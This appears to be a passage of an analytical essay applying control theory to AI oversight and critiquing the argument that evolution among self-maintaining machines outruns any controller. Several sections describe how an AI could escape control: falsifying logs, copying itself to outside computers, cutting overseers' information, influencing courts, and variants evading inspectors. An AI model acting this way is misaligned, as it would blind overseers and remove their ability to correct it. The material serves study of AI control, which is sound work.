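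| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome after A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Outcome after B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the controller answers disturbances 1 to 4 with A and the others with B, only outcomes 1 to 4 can happen. No rule can leave fewer than four outcomes, because with two responses for eight disturbances, the controller must use the same response for at least four disturbances, and those four lead to different outcomes. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes.

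The law holds only if, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, a condition people often leave out when they apply it. A roof doesn't meet this condition. It keeps the floor dry in rain, hail and snow, so a single response deals with all three. The number of outcomes also doesn't show whether they are good. If outcomes 1 to 4 are all safe, two responses are enough for complete control.

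When the law does apply, tighter control requires more responses. A controller that can make three two-way choices before the outcome is settled has eight responses, which may be enough to secure a single outcome. Intelligence can't raise the limit set by a fixed list of responses, but it can sometimes add new ones, as when researchers discover a drug for a disease that nobody could treat before.

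### The data-rate theorem

Ashby's law concerns the number of possibilities at a single moment, while the data-rate theorem gives the number of bits per step that a controller needs to keep up with growing errors.

Let x be a machine's distance from its safe setting. If nobody acts, x grows eightfold at each step. The controller can add any number u, so the next value is 8x + u. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval 1 millimetre wide. After one step, that interval is 8 millimetres wide. Choosing u shifts the whole interval but doesn't narrow it, so only new information can narrow it.

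If the sensor sends R bits per step, it can identify which of 2ᴿ equal pieces of the interval contains x. This leaves the controller with an uncertainty of 1/2ᴿ about x, which grows to 8/2ᴿ by the next step.

| Bits per step | Width after 1 step | Width after 10 steps | If an unknown disturbance also adds 1 mm of uncertainty per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 mm | 1,024 mm | Grows without limit |
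| 3 | 1 mm | 1 mm | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 0.5 mm | 0.001 mm | Settles at 2 mm |

If errors grow eightfold each step, three bits per step are just enough to stop the interval growing, because 2³ = 8. The controller needs more than three to shrink the interval or withstand disturbances. In general, if errors grow by a factor a each step, it needs more than log₂ a bits per step to do either.

A better code or a longer memory doesn't help. Over n steps the controller receives nR bits, so it can choose among at most 2ⁿᴿ courses of action. Each only shifts an interval that has become 8ⁿ times wider. If 2ⁿᴿ is smaller than 8ⁿ, some starting values will end up outside any interval of the original width, whoever chose the courses of action. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) adds that disturbances and delays never reduce the number of bits needed.

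When a controller must stabilize several quantities, only those that would otherwise grow add to the minimum data rate it needs. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the minimum for a linear system without noise is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of its unstable growth factors. If one error grows eightfold per step, another doubles and a million others shrink, the minimum is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 bits per step. An ordinary link that carries a billion bits per second delivers a million bits every millisecond, which is enough in principle to control about 333,000 quantities, even if each would otherwise grow eightfold in that time.

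By this theorem, control is therefore impossible below a threshold and possible above it, if the actuators are strong enough. Anyone using it to show that AI is uncontrollable has to estimate how many dangerous quantities are growing, how fast they grow, and how much information any controller could get about them. The total number of effects doesn't matter if most of them die away.

Other limits apply even with plenty of bits. Hendrik Bode found one in the 1940s, for feedback loops with some delay. If such a controller halves the effect of disturbances over half of all frequencies, it must at least double their effect, on average, over the other half. A machine built to resist slow vibrations will therefore react more to some faster ones, which is harmless if the faster ones are rare. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses information theory to derive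 limits that hold for any stabilising controller that can't see the future, including one that learns.

### When the controller doesn't know the system

The calculation with a = 8 assumed that the controller knows the growth factor. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that control theory requires a known system and sufficient feedback. They conclude that designing controls to limit failures "will be impossible" if the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained, at least until work on provable world models succeeds.

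This is too strong as a general rule. If the growth factor is unknown but fixed, the controller can learn it from a single step, because it knows x before and after the step and what it added. Control is harder when the factor keeps changing unpredictably. Suppose the factor can be anything from 8 − s to 8 + s at each step, and the controller has a perfect sensor. Its best move is to add −8x, which leaves an error of at most s times x. If s is 0.5, the error at least halves at every step. If s is 2, the error can double at every step whatever the controller does, so in the worst case no mind can contain it.

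Random variation is less of a problem than variation chosen by an opponent. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) deals with a growth factor that has no upper limit, and its full title states that a finite number of bits is enough to stabilize the system. So there is also a limit to how much ignorance of the system a controller can tolerate, and it depends on how quickly the system changes compared with how quickly the controller can learn.

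### How much disorder a measurement can remove

Touchette and Lloyd proved a similar limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has 3 bits of entropy, and one whose state is certain has zero. Their main theorem is that a controller that measures the system can remove at most as much entropy as a blind controller could, plus one bit for each bit of information it has gathered.

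Their simplest example is a system that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, which a controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping it without measuring it leaves it equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after measuring one bit, the controller can flip the system only when it is 1, so that it always ends up at 0. One bit of information has removed one bit of entropy, which is the most the theorem allows.

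Different hardware can remove the same uncertainty without the controller measuring anything. For example, a spring can always pull a switch back to 0. The second law of thermodynamics still requires at least as much entropy to appear elsewhere, usually as heat. Under the theorem, designers can therefore either have the controller gather information or build a system that settles into a safe state by itself.

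Lower entropy is not enough for control, as Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge. A valve that is certain to be stuck open has zero entropy, even if it should be closed. Their theorem also covers only one round of measuring and acting. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers that use memory, learning and adaptation to future work, but the argument behind the data-rate theorem covers them.

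### Chaos limits prediction more than control

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A standard example is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step to rx(1 − x). When r = 4, a small error in x doubles on average at every step.

Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches 0.1. The forecast lasts about 17 steps if the starting value is accurate to one part in a million, and about 37 if it is accurate to one part in a trillion. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only about 20 steps, because the length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the precision.

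Imprecise measurement limits how far ahead any mind can forecast a chaotic system. If errors in a chaotic machine double every second, and an observer knows the position of one of its parts to within 10⁻³⁵ metres, the forecast could be wrong by a metre after 116 seconds. That initial precision is roughly the Planck length, below which physicists doubt that distance means anything.

Such a machine may still be controllable. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, repeated adjustments can stabilise a chaotic system. Chaotic motion keeps passing close to states where the system would stay if it reached them exactly. In their method, the controller waits until the system comes near one of these states, then makes the adjustments needed to keep it there.

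With r = 3.8 the motion is chaotic, but x = 0.7368 stays fixed, because 3.8 × 0.7368 × 0.2632 is again about 0.7368. If x is 0.7468, or 0.01 too high, the next value without a nudge is 0.7185, or 0.018 too low. If the controller raises r by 2.4 percent for that one step, the next value is instead 0.7360, less than 0.001 too low. The controller changes r by about 9.3 times the current error, so the nudges become smaller as x approaches the target.

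Near the target, errors grow by a factor of 1.8 per step, so by the data-rate theorem the controller needs only about 0.85 bits per step, plus a little more to cope with noise. To predict the r = 4 motion for 1,000 steps, a forecaster would need to know the starting value to about 300 decimal places. The controller doesn't need all its information at the start, as the forecaster does, because it can measure as it goes and each correction removes old errors before they grow.

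The method can hold the system only in a state that the system could already stay in, not in any state the controller chooses. The controller must also know how the system behaves near the target. A large disturbance can push the system away, and the controller must then wait for it to come near the target again. That wait may be very long if errors grow in many directions at once. Still, a chaotic system can be unpredictable and controllable, just as the chess program's moves can be unpredictable but always legal.

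### A controller inside the world it controls

A real controller is part of the world, so it can't hold an exact record of the whole world's state. If the controller has n possible states, and the rest of the world can be in at least two states for each of them, the whole world has at least 2n possible states. At least two of those must include the same controller state, and the controller can't tell them apart at that moment.

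Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system obeys classical or quantum physics. An observer outside the system might be able to. The theorem rules out complete self-knowledge, but not knowledge of the few things that matter for safety.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) examined machines that observe, predict or remember. He described each machine by how someone sets it up and the yes-or-no answer it gives. A machine *infers* a quantity if, for every possible value, someone can set it up so that it is certain to answer correctly whether the quantity has that value.

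Every such machine fails on some question. Suppose someone asks a machine whether a lamp will be off at noon, and has wired the lamp to come on if the machine answers yes and stay off if it answers no. Either answer will be wrong. The machine would still fail if it had more time, were more powerful than any ordinary computer, or even had the correct answer written into its program. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that results of this kind hold even for machines that cannot refer to themselves.

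But another machine, whose answer isn't connected to the lamp, could be right every time. Wolpert proves that for any quantity that can take at least two values, some possible machine can infer it. So, as with program checkers, every machine has some quantity it can't infer, but another machine could infer it.

Two machines can't both infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently. If they could, someone could set the first to agree with the second and the second to disagree with the first, which is a contradiction. Even when chance is involved, there is a limit on how accurate both can be. If each machine has two settings, chosen independently and equally often, the product of their accuracy scores can't exceed 1/4, where a score of 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss.

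Wolpert extends these results to control and concludes that no device can control itself. This doesn't prove that an AI can't keep itself safe, because he uses a strong definition of control. Under it, a device controls a quantity only if it can both force the quantity to take any value and correctly answer any yes-or-no question about it. No device can do this for itself, because none can correctly answer a question like "Is your answer to this question no?" A device can still force its own answer to be yes or no, which Wolpert calls semi-control. It can also keep its temperature below 80 degrees, since its temperature is not its answer.

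For similar reasons, two independent devices can't control each other in this strong sense, but one may control the other. Wolpert writes that his limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular quantities, not every conceivable one.

### Delay and energy

Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. If a disturbance doubles every millisecond, it grows more than 10²⁰ times larger before a controller on the other side can detect it.

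As with the robot on Mars, the remedy is to put the controller close to the process. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection system, which works too fast for a person to supervise. Engineers control it by setting strict limits beforehand and having a machine enforce them. When delay requires many local controllers, someone also has to make sure that they work together.

Energy limits how much a controller can track. A controller with a finite memory must keep erasing old readings to make room for new ones, and by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Erasing one bit for each of the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms would take about 70,000 years, even if the controller could use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so energy rules out tracking every atom. But a single watt is enough, in principle, to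 erase more than 10²⁰ bits every second, so energy doesn't prevent a controller from tracking a few billion important quantities.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists both limits in a table of those that would bind a superintelligence. The table also includes the limited amount of information that fits into a finite space with finite energy, and the finite precision of measurements, which limits how well anyone can predict or control. Because of these limits, a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, but whether it could keep people safe depends on how much detail that requires.

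### When a coarse model is enough

The air in a living room contains about 10²⁷ molecules, but a thermostat controls the room's temperature with one reading. It doesn't need to track individual molecules because turning on the heater makes a cold room warmer whatever they are doing.

In general, a controller can treat many detailed states as one if the same action is safe in all of them and always leads to a state where it again has a safe action. Its sensors must also distinguish groups of states that need different actions. As with the weather over the tank, the controller needs only a limit on the combined effect of the details it ignores.

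Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby as showing that a good decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. The theorem is known for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but it proves something weaker. Roughly, it proves that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. The thermostat's rule, "heater on below 20 degrees", is a model in this sense, although it contains no physics.

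A coarse model fails if it groups together states that need different actions. According to Chin and colleagues, the sensors on an Uber test car in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her in 2018, but the car's model failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

A coarse model also fails if something too small to notice grows quickly. Suppose a single virus particle gets into a water supply, where its numbers somehow double every hour. After a day there are about 17 million particles. A sensor that needs a million particles to detect the virus raises the alarm after 20 hours, and one a thousand times more sensitive raises it after 10. As with chaos, the extra warning time grows only logarithmically with precision, but those ten hours may be enough to shut the supply down. Things that copy themselves are therefore much harder for coarse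 models to handle than the air in a room, which is why Ellen's claim that self-maintaining machinery needs more control than is available depends so heavily on evolution.

### What the limits mean for overseeing AI

Some people who study limits to control have begun working on this directly. In 2025, Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* page listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Anders Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron.

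The most detailed recent attempt to apply the theory is the 2026 framework by Chin and colleagues. They think anyone in control must have enough variety to meet disturbances and must be able to set and change goals, run a working control loop, and keep the goals of subordinate parts sufficiently in line with their own. They also distinguish *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system could do, from *effective variety*, which is what it will actually do. For example, a heater that could warm a house in a blizzard won't do so if its owner has limited its power to save fuel.

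AI can upset the balance by making the environment harder to deal with or by reducing what people can do. For example, it can produce fake evidence that takes courts much more work to check than it took to make. In randomised trials that Chin and colleagues describe, people who had worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57 percent of them once it was taken away, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had it. Humanity can therefore lose some control without any AI gaining it, and long before AI becomes superintelligent.

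Chin and colleagues apply Ashby's law in words, without counting disturbances or responses, so their framework can't show that disturbances must come to outnumber responses. A single response may deal with many disturbances, as a roof does with different kinds of weather. For example, courts that accepted only recordings digitally signed by the camera could reject most fakes without examining each one, though they would also exclude some genuine evidence.

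Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody can have absolute control. No goal is certain to be achieved, every control loop can fail, no system has enough different responses to counter every possible disturbance, and anyone who delegates gives up some power. This rules out a perfect guarantee but leaves open how reliable control can be. Losing control of a part also doesn't always mean losing control of the whole. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five.

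They also describe a trade-off in which tighter rules keep a subordinate's goals in line but leave it fewer ways to deal with surprises. For example, an AI limited to ten approved actions is easier to oversee than one allowed to do anything, but it may be unable to help in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

Unlike a leaking tank, AI can interfere with the channels through which people control it. The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, examines how each overseer senses, understands, decides and acts. A company sees what its AI is doing mainly through logs, so it would lose sight of an AI that falsified them. An AI that copied itself to outside computers would escape both the company's sensors and its actuators. Regulators face delays because safety standards can take years to write. The essay also describes how AI could influence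 the courts, politicians and researchers who are supposed to keep it in check.

The data-rate theorem assumes a fixed number of bits per step. If an AI can reduce that number, an overseer who was above the threshold may fall below it, and would need a separate channel to find out. Hardware that records an AI's actions where the AI can't alter them would protect the number of bits, but wouldn't ensure that the person reading them understands them. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can meaningfully supervise AI-written changes to complex software as they happen, because even the developers often don't understand what a change will do. They note that developers can still test such changes, or obtain formal guarantees about them, before the code runs.

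## The argument that evolution outruns control

Things that copy themselves are hard to control because a controller may notice them only when they are already numerous. Landry's argument, called substrate-needs convergence, is that self-maintaining machinery would always have this problem with its own parts. (A *substrate* is the material something is made of, such as silicon or living tissue.) Landry argues that parts that happened to help themselves last and spread would multiply, that no controller could hold them back forever, and that the conditions they created would kill people.

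The argument's defenders differ in how much they claim. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to Petillo's essays on the subject, presents it as the theory that nobody could, even in principle, build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life. *On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, calls it "strictly impossible" to keep AGI aligned from outside in the long term. In his own summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo tries to show only that the argument is plausible.

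The argument is about AGI as Ellen defines it in *The Control Problem*, which is machinery of hard, artificial materials that can pursue outcomes in many domains and can run, repair and replace all its parts without people. This machinery includes the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that supply it, so a program that runs on chips from human-run factories doesn't qualify, however intelligent it is. Ellen thinks companies are moving towards such machinery as they replace their workers, since an economy that no longer needed people anywhere in its supply chains would be an AGI by this definition.

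### Nine steps

Petillo's summary has nine steps, which in simpler words are:

1. Every system, however intelligent, can sense, model and act on only part of its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it can't foresee.
3. As a result, some of its parts will eventually act in ways that make them grow more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
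5. To protect the original goals against selection, the system would need more than "the maximum degree of control available to any system of any type".
6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines can outcompete living things.
9. The AI will therefore expand until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever goals its builders gave it.

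Ellen expects this to take decades to centuries, and Landry has estimated less than 500 years. Evolution took billions of years to get from the first cells to people, but machines can copy code almost instantly, build new hardware in days or months, and reuse abilities they already have.

The changes in steps 2 and 3 include random damage, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, but Petillo also counts code that the system learns, new arrangements of hardware, and new connections between old parts. No part needs to have growth as a goal. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of feathers. Some small dinosaurs had hair-like growths on their forelimbs, which later became useful, without any planning, for gliding and then for flying.

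Something simple can also redirect something much more capable. Ellen's example is the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which changes a rat's brain so that the rat no longer fears the smell of cat urine. The parasite then reproduces inside the cat that eats the rat.

Step 7 is weaker than it looks. Petillo supports it by pointing out that factories make silicon wafers with heat and chemicals that would kill a person. But the furnaces stand in buildings where people work comfortably, so conditions that machines need can be harmless to people a few metres away.

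The greater danger is growth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If machines increased that by 2.3 percent a year, it would grow tenfold every century, and in less than 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of this energy would become heat, which would make the planet too hot for people whatever the machines were made of. The conclusion would therefore follow from unlimited growth on Earth even if step 7 were false.

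Porter objected that machines have the rest of the solar system to grow in. Ellen replied that this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but any that stayed would go on multiplying. Ellen's reply seems right if nothing stops the machines that stay, so the argument depends mainly on step 5. Several people who discussed Petillo's summary, including Ellen, also called step 5 the crux.

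### The case for step 5

Ellen supports step 5 mainly with the comparison from the reply to Porter, that selection acts on all of a system's effects while control reaches only some of them. A controller has to sense and model an effect before correcting it, but selection works whether or not anything has detected the effect.

According to Ellen, more intelligence makes this worse because it requires more parts, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. For example, 1,000 parts form about 500,000 pairs, and 2,000 form about two million. If each part can monitor a fixed number of pairs, doubling the number of parts halves the share of pairs the system can monitor.

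In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo suggests that critics underestimate the problem because they think about control as engineers usually do. Engineers pick a goal, build something to achieve it and try to reduce the errors. Petillo calls this *wide-to-narrow* control and agrees that people are good at it, as the safety of jet aircraft shows. *Narrow-to-wide* control means managing everything else an invention does to the world, including effects that in turn change its makers. Engineers have put much less effort into this for jets, whose military uses have probably influenced later designs.

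The plough had more dramatic effects. It increased the food supply, but it also contributed to dense populations, powerful elites and large wars, which created demand for new technology. Nobody who made an early plough could have planned for this. Petillo thinks an AGI would need narrow-to-wide control on an enormous scale because it would affect the whole world. It would have to manage many parts that learn different things in different places and keep affecting one another.

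Petillo grants that an AI with good values would try to correct its side effects, and that this could keep drawing it back towards a good world, as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. But selection also draws the system towards growth. Petillo thinks selection is the stronger pull, because it acts on every part all the time and can exploit any flaw in the controls.

One reader told Ellen that this claim seemed more asserted than proven. Ellen replied by explaining the comparison between control and selection at greater length, and added that a critic would have to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model in its own hardware. That puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People who want to build such machinery should have to show that it is safe, but anyone who says that no possible controller could make it safe is making a universal claim and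 has to support it.

Petillo left the proof of step 5 out of the summary. In a later discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo said that it depends on mathematics from control theory Petillo did not understand well enough to write about, and that someone else was working on a proof. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen answered that people would first need to understand the argument as a whole, which had taken several long calls with the few who had tried.

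Landry offered one piece of mathematics in that discussion, a version of Rice's theorem, which is about arbitrary programs and doesn't show that a particular machine is unpredictable.

### A factory with an inspector

The tank with 999 uncontrolled quantities showed that a system can keep people safe while controlling only a tiny share of its effects. But those quantities didn't copy themselves, so a toy world with parts that do is a fairer test of Ellen's argument.

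Suppose a factory contains robots that build robots. A faithful robot builds two copies of itself each month and then wears out. One copy in a million comes out as a variant, which builds three copies a month. Limited materials keep the total number of robots constant, so the two types compete for a share. Each month an inspector finds and scraps some of the variants before they build anything.

| Share of variants scrapped each month | Long-run result |
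|---|---|
| 90 percent | There is about one variant for every 8.5 million faithful robots |
| 50 percent | There is about one variant for every 500,000 faithful robots |
| 25 percent | Variants outnumber faithful robots after about eight and a half years |
| None | Variants outnumber faithful robots after less than three years |

Variants build one and a half times as many copies as faithful robots, so the variants fall behind if the inspector scraps more than about a third of them. The inspector doesn't need to find every variant, predict what variants will do or know why they appear. Continuous selection doesn't change this, because the inspector also removes variants continuously.

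Biology has a similar threshold, which comes from the chemist Manfred Eigen, who asked in 1971 how long a message the first self-copying molecules could have carried. Let Q be the chance that a copy is perfect, and suppose the original version leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do. The original keeps a stable share of the population if σQ is greater than 1, Eigen's *error threshold*, and otherwise disappears among its mutants.

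If a message has L symbols and each is miscopied with probability u, then Q is (1 − u)ᴸ. If σ is 2 and there is one error per 10,000 symbols, the threshold is about 6,900 symbols. A message of 1,000 symbols would survive in about 81 percent of the population, but one of 10,000 symbols would be lost, however useful it was.

Digital copying is far more accurate than this, but Eigen's formula also shows why accuracy isn't enough in Ellen's case. Without the inspector, each faithful robot leaves only two thirds as many copies as a variant, so σ is 2/3 and σQ is below 1 however small the error rate is. Only perfect copying, which would produce no variants, could save the faithful robots. With an inspector that scraps 90 percent of variants, σ rises to about 6.7, and the faithful robots survive easily. Control can therefore reverse the direction of selection by changing which robots leave the most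 copies.

### Variants that the inspector misses

The factory table assumes that every variant is equally easy to find. Dropping that assumption strengthens Ellen's argument. Suppose the inspector always finds 999 of every 1,000 kinds of variant but never finds the last kind. It then catches 99.9 percent of new variants, yet in a large enough factory the undetected kind will outnumber the faithful robots after about four years. Inspection also removes that kind's competitors. Control therefore depends on whether there is any fast-growing variant that the inspector can't detect.

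A variant that hides from the inspector can still be detected by its growth, because a controller can measure totals without tracing every cause. The variant has to use materials and energy, and its numbers rise by half each month relative to those of the faithful robots. If the factory also takes a monthly census that detects any unfamiliar group once it makes up 1 percent of all robots, about 11 months remain before that group is in the majority. Similarly, machines would have to increase the Earth's energy use thousands of times over before they overheated the planet, and that increase would be hard to miss.

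The harm could be less obvious, such as a slow build-up of a chemical that nobody measures. Ellen also argues that many variants could help the rest of the machinery work better, unlike an infection, so the system would gain nothing by removing them. Safeguards for people, however, would use the machinery's resources without benefiting it. Ellen compares these safeguards to a faulty immune system that kills useful gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove the safeguards.

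I think this is the best version of the argument, because it applies to the inspector as well as to the robots. Among many factories, any that save money by doing without an inspector will grow faster. But selection among factories also has a threshold. It can remove inspectors only if some factories lose them and the others don't notice and step in before the uninspected ones become too strong.

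Living bodies offer some evidence about whether control gets harder with size. Petillo compares growth-oriented parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses, though some escape and kill their host. Elephants seem to die of cancer less often than people, even though they have many more cells that could turn cancerous. One likely reason is that they have about twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while people have only one. This shows that a larger system can control its parts better than a smaller one, but not that such control can last for centuries, since elephants live for only about 60 years.

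### Instincts, customs and defectors

Porter used toilet training to argue that an individual AI could have something like an instinct against pollution, and India's sacred cows to argue that a civilisation of AIs could have a custom against exploiting weaker species. Porter accepted that machines' physical needs would put some pressure on them, but saw no reason why that pressure must override such restraint. Porter also admitted that restraint can be fragile, since most domesticated animals probably become wild again within a few generations of release.

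Ellen gave several reasons why the cows are a poor comparison. Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short on the timescale of human evolution. Cows and people are both mammals and need much the same environment. People in India also benefit from cows by milking them, and some slaughter or export them. Another commenter pointed out that the custom lets families with too little land keep a cow, because the cow can graze on other people's land. So the custom may have survived partly because people benefit from it, and machines that no longer needed people would lack that motive.

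These replies weaken the analogy, but Porter only needs to show that a society can keep a rule even when following it is a disadvantage. Ellen's stronger reply is that restraint would have to be almost universal. If even a few machines did not leave the Earth alone, they could multiply until they had killed everyone.

That would be true if the others did nothing. But a rule can hold even when some people break it, as laws against theft do, if those who keep it stop those who don't. In the factory, the faithful robots survive even though new variants appear every month. Ellen's figure of nearly 100 percent therefore applies to whether someone eventually stops each dangerous lineage. That is much easier than getting every machine to behave, but still demanding, because a single lineage that nobody stops in time would be enough.

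### Backups and what they can't cover

Porter also suggested using very many safeguards, so that disaster would require all of them to fail at once. Someone else, commenting on Petillo's summary, argued similarly that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a superintelligence could stay well within its limits and use its spare capacity for backups, so that small errors would cancel out.

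The arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose a machine stores five copies of its goals. Every day it compares them and restores any that disagree with the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of being corrupted in a day, independently of the rest, the chance that at least three go wrong on the same day is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. The goals would last about 280 years on average. With nine copies, they would last about 225,000 years.

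As with von Neumann's bundles of wires, the weak point is the assumption that copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a faulty update that corrupts every copy. The goals would then last less than 28 years on average, even with a million copies. Adding copies can't prevent failures from shared causes, but different designs, separate locations and staggered updates can make them rarer.

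Another commenter imagined an AI with 100 layers of defence. If evolution damaged one layer, the other 99 would report it and the AI would replace it, so a variant would have to get past all 100 at once. This protection depends on the AI detecting and repairing each damaged layer. Suppose a random change has a 1 in 10 chance of defeating any particular layer. The chance of defeating all 100 at once is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if failures go unnoticed, evolution can defeat the layers one at a time, keeping each success. That takes only about ten tries per layer, or about 1,000 in all.

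Ellen accepts that backups work well in aeronautics, where engineers know what must stay safe and the software seldom changes, but objects that an AGI would keep changing its code and hardware in ways its original safeguards weren't designed for. A defender of the argument added that even aeronautics has surprises. In 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway came off a Boeing 737 Max in flight, although two fatal crashes had already led to closer scrutiny of the aircraft. No control system had allowed for the particular mistakes that left out the panel's bolts.

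The case shows that controllers overlook things, but people could correct this error. Everyone on board survived, and the regulator grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them. Such an oversight would doom humanity only if it did irreversible harm before anyone could respond.

Over long periods, the total risk depends mostly on whether the safeguards are getting better or worse. A safeguard with a constant one in a million chance of fatal failure each year has a total risk of about 0.1 percent over 1,000 years but about 63 percent over a million. If that yearly chance instead halves every 1,000 years, the total never rises above about 0.2 percent. If it doubles every 1,000 years, failure becomes more likely than not after about 9,400 years. Ellen expects the yearly risk to rise because the machinery would keep growing more complex and selection would keep favoring changes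 that the safeguards miss. Porter hopes that superhuman care could make failures rare even on geological timescales, which would require the yearly risk to stay extremely low or keep falling. Neither has a way to calculate this risk.

### Would the argument also doom humanity?

People can't foresee all the effects of their actions either. They often gain by pursuing growth at the expense of others, and the planet is finite. If unforeseen effects and selection for growth were enough to destroy the biosphere, humanity would seem bound to destroy it even without AI.

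In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo replies that people depend on the biosphere, so they suffer when they damage it, and this pushes them back towards living within its limits. Machines of silicon and metal would not face this pressure. Petillo claims only that people still have a chance to change course, not that they will certainly survive.

The difference is real, but the reply also concedes that a strong enough opposing force can balance the pressure to grow, even in a system that can't predict all its effects. As one commenter pointed out, an AI's values and security systems would be opposing forces too. So the argument works only if dependence on nature is strong enough to save people and no safeguard could be strong enough to restrain machines.

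Petillo agreed that the relative strength of these forces was a crux, and hoped that researchers would investigate how they change as systems become more complex. This reasonable plan doesn't fit well with Petillo's summary, which describes the gap between necessary and possible control as a difference in kind, not degree. If the outcome depends on which force is stronger, there may be a threshold, as in the factory, and some machinery may be on the safe side of it.

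People could also make AI depend on them, for example by never letting it make its own chips. An AI that cared about people and believed Landry's argument might choose to stay dependent. One commenter compared such an AI to a villager who learns that he is turning into a werewolf and will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon, and who would find a way to stop himself if he really cared about them.

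Landry objected that this takes lasting care for people as given, when the argument is that it can't last. Petillo answered that an AI that found the problem while still in a laboratory could warn its makers, but one that had spread across the world might be unable to stop, because shutting down would leave behind the parts that were hardest to shut down. And if a careful AI limited itself, someone else could build one without such limits. That may well happen, but it would be a failure of human cooperation, not a limit on what every controller can do.

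### Goals that last a million years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the strongest case against Landry's conclusion, though they do not address it. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, and to build institutions that would pursue those goals for at least millions of years. If they are right, selection need not replace the goals that people give to machines. They do not recommend preserving goals in this way, and note that preserving bad ones could be a catastrophe.

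Their argument starts with error correction by repetition and majority vote, as in von Neumann's machines. The hardware needed per step grows slowly with the length of the calculation, so 10²⁴ steps need only about twice as much per step as 10¹² do. A meteor strike on a data centre could still destroy every copy there, so an institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any it lost.

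Landry and Ellen think that people with a background in mathematics or physics expect too much of error correction. It works for bits, because a bit is either right or wrong. Engineers check messages sent between computers with checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the message, and they check programs for the signatures of known viruses. But success at one level doesn't solve the problem at the next, and in a neural network that learns from the internet, it may be unclear what counts as an error. Checking also takes time, during which the effects of a harmful change can spread.

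Ellen adds that monitoring all the effects of a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself contains, and that the monitoring code has its own effects, which would also need monitoring. This would be a serious problem if a controller had to track every effect, but many useful checks are much smaller than what they check. For example, a 32-bit checksum can cover a message of 12,000 bits and miss only about one random corruption in four billion.

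A checksum can show that something has changed, but not whether a deliberate change is an improvement. *AGI and Lock-in* agrees with Landry about this. Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but its goals might still shift as it correctly processes new information. If its goals are connected to everything else it knows, as people's seem to be, learning about the world could change them.

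Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose further safeguards:

- For an important decision, the institution would start up fresh copies of the original AI, describe the situation to each in a different way, and compare their judgments.
- It would often reset ordinary workers to a state that it had tested thoroughly.
- Workers that needed long experience would have supervisors with less experience, whose goals had had less opportunity to drift and who could block anything catastrophic.
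- If some kind of information kept causing trouble, the institution could avoid it, and in the extreme it could stop all progress in philosophy or technology.

Resets partly address the worry about gradual change, because a variant can't build on its successes if the institution keeps returning to the original. Similarly, each new animal grows from a single cell and leaves its parent's tumours behind. But a reset also restores any blind spots the original had. If the original mind never thought to measure a certain pollutant, every fresh copy would fail to measure it for the same reason.

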